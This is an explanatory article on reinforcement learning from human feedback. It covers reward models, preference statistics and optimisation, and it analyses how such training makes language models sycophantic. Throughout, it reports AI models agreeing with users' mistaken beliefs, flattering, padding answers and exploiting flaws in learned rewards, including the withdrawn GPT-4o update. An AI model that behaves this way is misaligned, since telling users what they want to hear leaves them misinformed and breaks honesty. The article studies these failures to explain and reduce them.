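# What optimising against human feedback teaches a language model

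## How is a model trained on human feedback?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Companies train these networks further to turn them into assistants, and much of that training raises a score that stands in for human approval. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write answers that the second network scores highly. RLHF made chatbots much more useful, but it has also produced unintended behaviour, such as flattery and padding. Explaining that behaviour requires knowing what each stage of the training optimises.

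The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a network to predict the answers. That network then supplied the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

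Researchers at OpenAI applied the idea to text in 2019 and 2020, training models to write summaries and to continue passages in a given style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended it to the whole range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3, producing InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT's training pipeline is still the clearest one to follow.

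### From raw text to a base policy

The network is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. This teaches it language, facts and many styles of writing, good and bad. But continuing a web page is a different task from helping the person who typed the prompt. For example, when prompted with a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the pretrained GPT-3 produced a series of invented questions and answers about the taste of enlightenment.

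Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range of answers the model is likely to give. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token, using about 13,000 prompts. The network can now be treated as a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over whole answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy after SFT, before any optimisation against feedback, is the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

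### Comparisons and the reward model

Choosing between two answers is quicker than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people could compare outputs more easily than they could give them absolute scores, with no loss of useful information. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The team collected such rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

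The reward model learns from these pairs. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, minus the final layer that outputs token probabilities. In its place sits a layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. Nobody ever tells the network what that number should be for a given answer, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

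$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. If raters prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. The sigmoid's inverse is the logarithm of the odds, so the difference in reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90% preference gives $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. Each increase of about 1.10 in the difference triples the odds.

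The reward model learns these differences by minimising a loss that is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. For each pair, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. In the 75% case, the average loss is 0.69 for a difference of 0 and 0.65 for a difference of 2.20. It is lowest, at 0.56, for a difference of 1.10, where the predicted split matches the observed one.

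The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The reward also measures how reliably people choose an answer, which can differ from how much better the answer is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices produces a large difference in score, while a vital correction that most raters overlook produces a small or even negative one. The formula also implies that raters' error rate approaches zero as the gap between two scores widens. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this holds for real people, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater picks at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

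### Optimising the policy

No person judges anything at the next stage. The InstructGPT team took about 31,000 prompts, let the policy answer them, scored the answers with the reward model, and used an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to nudge the network's weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of this stage as follows:

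$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. On its own, it would drive the policy towards the single highest-scoring answer. The second term penalises distance from the base policy, measured by KL divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the policy's own answers. If the base policy gave some answer with probability 1% and the trained policy gives it with probability 10%, the logarithm is $\ln 10$, about 2.30. Each time the policy writes that answer, its reward is reduced by 2.30 when $\beta = 1$, but by only 0.23 when $\beta = 10$. A larger $\beta$ thus lets the policy move further from the base policy to increase its reward. Many papers, including the InstructGPT paper, multiply the penalty by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it,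 so in those papers a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the base policy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. What it can't do is tell a good change from a bad one, because the charge depends only on how far the probabilities have moved. Becoming more accurate and becoming more flattering cost the same if they shift the distribution equally. (The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.)

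Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary next-token training into the updates, because their first optimised models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. This recovered most of the lost performance. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest resulting model to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Developers can also repeat the process, gathering comparisons of the new policy's answers and refitting the reward model. Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting feedback during training in this way stopped their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

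### Other ways to apply the same signal

Best-of-$N$ selection does not change the policy's weights. The developer draws $N$ answers from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Like $\beta$, $N$ controls how far the returned answers move from the base policy. A single draw has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth of the base policy's answers by reward. With $N = 16$, the chance that the returned answer comes from that tenth is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that algorithms like PPO usually move much further from the starting model in KL divergence than best-of-$N$ does.

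Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution of the objective above and solved it for the reward, which comes out as $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels, and the comparisons can train the policy directly through this loss:

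$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

If the base policy was equally likely to write either answer in the earlier 75% pair, the loss with $\beta = 1$ is lowest when the trained policy is three times as likely to write A as B. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is lowest at nine times. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the updates are strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, which reduces the compute needed. It still contains an implicit reward model, and the policy learns any bias in the comparisons directly.

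A developer can also train a model on ratings from its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another reward signal. Unlike a comparison, each of these ratings comes from the person who asked the question and judges one answer on its own. The updated model was so eager to please that OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

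### Where the reward comes from in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. When a program can check the result, developers prefer to reward the model for matching an answer key or writing code that passes its tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, while a learned reward is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. According to the guide, however, open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

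For those tasks, an AI grader often does the scoring. The developer writes a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. Another language model judges the answer against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependence on the quality of the judge as the drawback of this method. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several systems that combine correctness checks with a reward model or an AI judge's preferences.

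Published training recipes now rely much less on human raters. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open family of models, trains its reasoning models in three stages: SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The comparisons for the DPO stage come largely from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is automatically ranked above a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trains separate specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distils more than ten of them into a single model. Kili Technology, a data-labelling firm, reports that for work that is hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced a reward model that outputs only a number with one that generates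 assessments. This reduced the need for human annotation but still required data built around rubrics. However, Anthropic (2026) says the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback, alongside text generated by other models, in a process meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with a written constitution.

### What people want, what raters approve, what the reward model predicts

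Suppose someone asks a model to check a tax calculation that contains a mistake. On reflection, they would want the model to point it out. A rater who has only a minute and misses the mistake may prefer an answer that says the calculation looks fine. A reward model fitted to many such choices may then score reassurance highly even on prompts where a rater would have caught the error. Training directly raises only the reward model's score, which can differ from what a rater approves in the moment, and both can differ from what people would want on reflection.

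A rater's immediate approval is a proxy for what the user would prefer on reflection, partly because the rater is usually someone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had to guess what the writer of a prompt intended, without seeing how the answer would be used. They also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team cared about most. So by the researchers' own account, the training comparisons recorded something other than what they most wanted. When users rate the answers themselves, nobody has to guess their intent, but the ratings can still be hasty. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

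Reflective preference is an idealisation. People differ in what they would endorse after thinking it over, and Ouyang and colleagues say that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. But we still need the idea to explain what has gone wrong when a user happily accepts a false answer.

The reward model's prediction is in turn a proxy for approval. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which limits how accurate any predictor could be. If every pair of answers was equally contested, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would be right about 84% of the time; if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be right about 73% of the time. The reward models may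 therefore have learned nearly everything predictable about their raters, or missed a fair amount, and average accuracy doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how accurate the reward model will be on the answers that optimisation goes on to produce, since most of the comparisons involved answers from the supervised policies.

When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions partly caused this, because they had asked labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. Labellers may have come to favour answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned that preference from them.

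AI graders and automatic checks change this chain but still leave a gap between the reward and what people want. An AI judge replaces the rater's approval with a model's verdict. A unit test removes prediction error, because the reward is exactly what the test computes, but somebody still has to decide that passing those tests is a fair sign of the program they want.

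## What do human comparisons teach the reward model?

A comparison records which answer a rater chose, but not why. The reward model has to infer from thousands of choices which properties tend to help an answer win. Accuracy is one, but confidence, length and agreement with the user can also help, whether or not the answer is right.

### Which features win

The simplest way to connect features to choices is to assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to an answer's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

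$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much the feature adds to the gap in score.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted this formula to 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 judged each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The 23 fitted weights predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did only slightly better, at about 72%, though it may have reached its predictions differently.

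No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest, though an authoritative tone sometimes outranked it. Truthfulness also helped. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a weight of $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24, and these small weights add up. Suppose one answer is more agreeable, more assertive and better written than its rival, the rival is more truthful, and all four features carry a weight of 0.24. The less truthful answer then leads by 0.48 and wins 62% of the time.

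The regression shows only a correlation, and its agreement feature is broad. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so respecting someone's taste in novels and endorsing a false belief both counted as agreement. Controlling for truthfulness only partly separates these cases.

A reward model computes its score from the internal representation it inherited from pretraining, not from a list of named features. That representation can bring biases of its own, and training puts weight on whatever in it predicts the raters' choices. If confident wording and accuracy usually occur together in the data, the choices alone may not show which one the raters wanted.

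### Errors that raters miss

Raters can only penalise errors they notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

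The crowdworkers' error marks were themselves unreliable. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made some of the models' answers cautious and others assertive. The crowdworkers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers to estimate the true error rates. With no instruction about tone, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones. Assertive answers therefore contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often.

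The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not a neutral standard, and cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion much. A reward model fitted to such judgements would be trained on comparisons in which confident errors win as if they were correct answers, and nothing in the data would mark them as errors.

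Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but this doesn't show whether assertive wording made answers seem better or better answers seemed more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers too, until they became repetitive, so some padding could raise an answer's rating.

### When does agreement outscore correction?

For sycophancy, the important question is whether the reward model gives higher scores to agreeing with a mistaken user than to correcting them. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The reward tilt is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues traced its sign back to a single property of the raters' choices, which they call the mixed-pair bias statistic:

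$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is drawn from the base policy's agreeing answers and $y_0$ from its correcting ones. The statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer beats the correcting one.

It leaves out comparisons between two agreeing answers or two correcting ones. Those comparisons affect which agreeing answer scores highest, for instance, but they can't determine how high the whole group scores relative to the other, because predictions depend on differences in score. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, constrains the gap between the groups.

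If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the statistic $B(x)$ equals the tilt. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the fitted difference $r(y_1) - r(y_0)$ equals the log-odds for each mixed pair. Averaged over the pairs, the log-odds give $B(x)$, and the fitted differences give the average of $r(y_1)$ minus the average of $r(y_0)$, which is the tilt. So when $B(x)$ is positive, the learned reward favours agreement on that prompt.

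This doesn't mean that agreement wins whenever most raters choose it. Say a user believes that antibiotics will cure their cold, and the base policy has one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing ones. Nine of the ten are polite reassurances, and each beats the correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user to take a friend's leftover pills at double the dose, and it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of the comparisons. But the average log-odds is

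$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 0.365 - 0.460 = -0.095$$

The learned reward is lower for agreement on average because one heavy loss outweighs nine mild wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the overall win rate is arbitrarily close to 100%, since log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero. The sign of the tilt can also depend on numbers that are hard to measure. If the tenth answer won 10% of the time, the overall win rate would rise only to 55%, but the tilt would become +0.15. A developer with only a few votes per pair could easily mistake one case for the other.

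### When the reward model cannot fit the choices

People's choices may not fit any set of scores. Raters might prefer answer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity. A single score per answer can't represent that cycle.

Shapira and colleagues show that the link between the statistic and the tilt survives if the misfit is small enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average gap between the true preference probabilities on mixed pairs and those the reward model predicts, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

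$$\text{tilt} \;\geq\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The denominator appears because log-odds change fastest near 0 and 1, where a small error in probability becomes a large error in score. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the correction is 0.22, and a uniform 56% preference for agreement would be just enough to guarantee a positive tilt. If the probabilities can range from 1% to 99%, the correction grows to 2.02, and the preference has to reach about 88%. So the guarantee is useful mainly for closely contested pairs.

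The paper also constructs a case in which the two signs differ, so that raters lean towards agreement by the paper's measure but the reward model learns a slight preference for correction. The case has two agreeing answers and two correcting ones, and the choices include a cycle: agreeing answer $b$ beats correcting answer $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ beats the other correction $c$ 94% of the time, and $c$ beats $b$ 64% of the time. The statistic is +0.32, mostly because $b$ beats $d$ so often. The best-fitting scores can't reproduce that win rate without getting the other pairs badly wrong, so they predict that $b$ beats $d$ only about 58% of the time, and the tilt is −0.07.

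### Does it matter who rates?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the belief is false, or the rater may hold the same belief and choose the answer that matches it.

The second reason leads to their author-coupling conjecture, that training produces more sycophantic rewards and policies when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Suppose 20% of people hold some misconception. They choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. Independent raters then choose agreement in 40% of comparisons, giving log-odds of −0.41. But if only people with the misconception write it into their prompts, and they rate the answers themselves, they choose agreement 80% of the time and the log-odds are +1.39.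 A thumbs-up from a chatbot's user is author-coupled because the user also wrote the prompt.

Shapira and colleagues state the conjecture without testing it. An earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that independent rating wouldn't remove the problem entirely. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with the user by picking the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who had not written the prompts, and had no internet access, compared these with answers that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconceptions were harder. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across the whole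 set, so some of its apparent bias towards agreement may have been a bias towards fuller answers.

### How strong is the pressure in real datasets?

A persuasive falsehood chosen from thousands of attempts is a hard test, and ordinary comparison data might contain few pairs that include one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined what raters chose in three datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, who usually compare answers from two different models. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment, which is meant to capture diverse values, has annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

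The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model grader sorted each claim into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. This separated agreement in general from inappropriate agreement, in which the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On 299 test items, the grader's label for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time, and every mismatch was a case that only the grader flagged.

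The margin in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same margin for inappropriate agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
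| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because raters generally like agreement. Many of the positive margins occur where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was about +14 in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Raters also tended to avoid answers that wrongly challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, this effect (a margin of −4.1) was twice the size of the effect for inappropriate agreement.

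The datasets differed where agreement was more likely to be wrong. For invalid claims about morality or other people, the margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The margin was also larger when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. It rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena as the stakes went from low to high, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

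The overall margins understate the pressure in one respect, because they count ties. If two answers show equal inappropriate agreement, the choice between them can't show whether raters prefer it, which is why the bias statistic uses only mixed pairs. In HH-RLHF, exactly one answer showed inappropriate agreement in about 15% of pairs, and raters chose that answer in 58% of them, a modest preference for the wrong answer. The rate was 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF result is close to the effect of up to 6 points that Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset, although it doesn't control for other features. So the two studies disagree more about how to interpret the effect than about its size.

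Appropriate agreement can also do harm if the reward model can't distinguish it from agreement with a user's mistakes. Suppose users are right in 90% of mixed pairs, where raters choose agreement 80% of the time, and wrong in the other 10%, where raters choose it only 30% of the time. A reward model that can detect the user's mistakes learns a tilt of −0.85 when the user is wrong. One that can't detect them learns a tilt of +1.10 in both cases, because raters chose agreement 75% of the time overall. It would then reward sycophancy even though raters mostly chose correction when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility of such a broad association between agreement and reward, but they analysed the labels without training a model on them. Shapira and colleagues found a positive tilt in public reward models roughly 30–40% of the time on prompts with a false belief.

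The differences between datasets only partly fit the author-coupling conjecture. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, and that dataset has by far the largest margin for invalid moral claims. But when users make an invalid claim and seem open to correction, Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three datasets with a negative margin. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of who did the rating.

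The figures for particular kinds of claim also deserve more caution than the totals. Two other graders found positive overall margins in all three datasets, but the graders agreed only moderately about which of two answers was more agreeable (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.29 and 0.41).

### Pressure from rubrics and user profiles

A reward for agreement can also come from sources other than human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt never mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against 20 such rubrics, and against 20 opposite ones that played down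 the same values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 at step 10.

The team had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 random values, the gap went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can reward agreement and that a model learns this in training, but not how often it happens in practice. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

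Their remaining study involved no training. The team gave 14 models the same prompts with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect. The profiles described synthetic people more explicitly than most real conversations describe a user, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. A model's sycophancy therefore depends on its context as well as its training, although earlier training may have made the models so responsive to profiles.

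## Which behaviours grow under optimisation?

A reward tilt affects users only once training acts on it. How much behaviour then changes depends on how strongly training optimises the reward and on what the base policy was already likely to write. If we ignore the limits of real networks, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which lets us work out which traits will become more common and by how much.

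### The ideal solution

Take one prompt, and let the policy give the possible answers any probabilities that sum to one. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds that worth by differentiating the objective. With $\beta$ as the optimisation strength, the condition is

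$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and divides by the average weight $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one again. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)/\beta$.

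If the reward model fits the Bradley-Terry formula, $e^{r_A - r_B}$ is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. Training then multiplies the base policy's odds of writing A instead of B by the raters' odds raised to the power $\beta$, which can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certain one in the model. For example, if raters prefer A 60% of the time, their odds are 1.5. If the base policy is equally likely to write either, then of the times the optimal policy writes one of the two, it writes A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 5$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$.

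### From rewards to traits

To see what happens to a trait, let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency under the optimal policy is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Shapira and colleagues subtract the original frequency and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

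A trait grows exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that among the answers the base policy would write, those with the trait carry more weight on average than those without it. This can happen without anyone wanting or noticing the trait. If the base policy's accurate answers tend to be longer, a reward for accuracy alone will lengthen the answers. The derivation does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it holds for unit tests as well as reward models.

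For a yes-or-no trait, the result is easiest to use when written in terms of odds. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of answers with the trait and $m_0$ the average weight of answers without it. The new odds of the trait are the old odds times $m_1/m_0$.

Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and every answer that agrees with it scores 1 while every answer that corrects it scores 0.5. At $\beta = 2$, the weights are $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^1 = 2.72$, so the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.72. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, its odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, and the trained policy agrees about 54% of the time. If the base policy agrees 2% of the time, the trained policy agrees about 5% of the time. With the same reward and $\beta$, agreement rises by 24 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second.

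The outcome depends on the base policy as well as the reward. The change in percentage points is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base policy's rate of agreement, so it is small when the policy nearly always does one thing. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, optimisation has almost nothing to amplify. But this protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. At $\beta = 10$, the factor is $e^5$, or 148, and the policy that began at 2% agrees 75% of the time.

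When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(g, r) = \beta\, p(1-p) \times \text{tilt}$$

The sign of the reward tilt then determines whether the trait becomes more or less common. In the example, the tilt is 0.5, and the approximation predicts a rise of 21 points at $\beta = 2$, close to the true rise of 24. A similar rule holds at larger $\beta$, where the trait's frequency changes with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward under the policy at that $\beta$. A rewarded trait that starts out rare therefore spreads slowly at first, fastest when about half the answers have it, and slowly again once most do.

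Under stronger optimisation, the behaviour with the higher average reward can become less common, because the exponential favours rare high scores. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which all agreeing answers score 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If 1% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0, the tilt is +0.97, strongly in favour of agreement. From a base rate of 30%, agreement rises to 49% at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 39% at $\beta = 2$ and 9% at $\beta = 3$ as the few high-scoring corrections become more likely. The reverse can also happen, with a few highly persuasive answers making agreement more common on a prompt where the average correction scores better.

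### The best-of-$N$ version

Best-of-$N$ selection has its own covariance formula, which describes the procedure exactly instead of an ideal limit. An answer comes back only if it is among the $N$ draws and none of the others beats it. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Leaving ties aside, selection multiplies the answer's base probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, and the trait's frequency changes by

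$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

With $N = 16$, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile about three times as likely, and the median answer about 2,000 times less likely. In the example above, the returned answer agrees with the user unless all $N$ draws are corrections. Because only the ranking matters, this would still be true if agreement scored 0.51 instead of 1. The table gives the final rate of agreement for three base policies.

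| Base rate of agreement | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 10$ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 2% | 5% | 75% | 8% | 28% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% | 76% | 99.7% |

The two methods still have much in common. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that the best-of-$N$ distribution approaches the KL-constrained solution as answers get longer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two weights. Setting them equal shows that they match only if the reward is a constant plus $\frac{N-1}{\beta}\ln U$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied the exponential weights to pools of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. The gain in a reference reward, a stand-in for true quality, grew with the number of training comparisons in the same way as under best-of-$N$.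 So best-of-$N$ experiments, which take much less compute than training, can give a fair idea of the direction in which training will push the model.

### Does the tilt predict the change?

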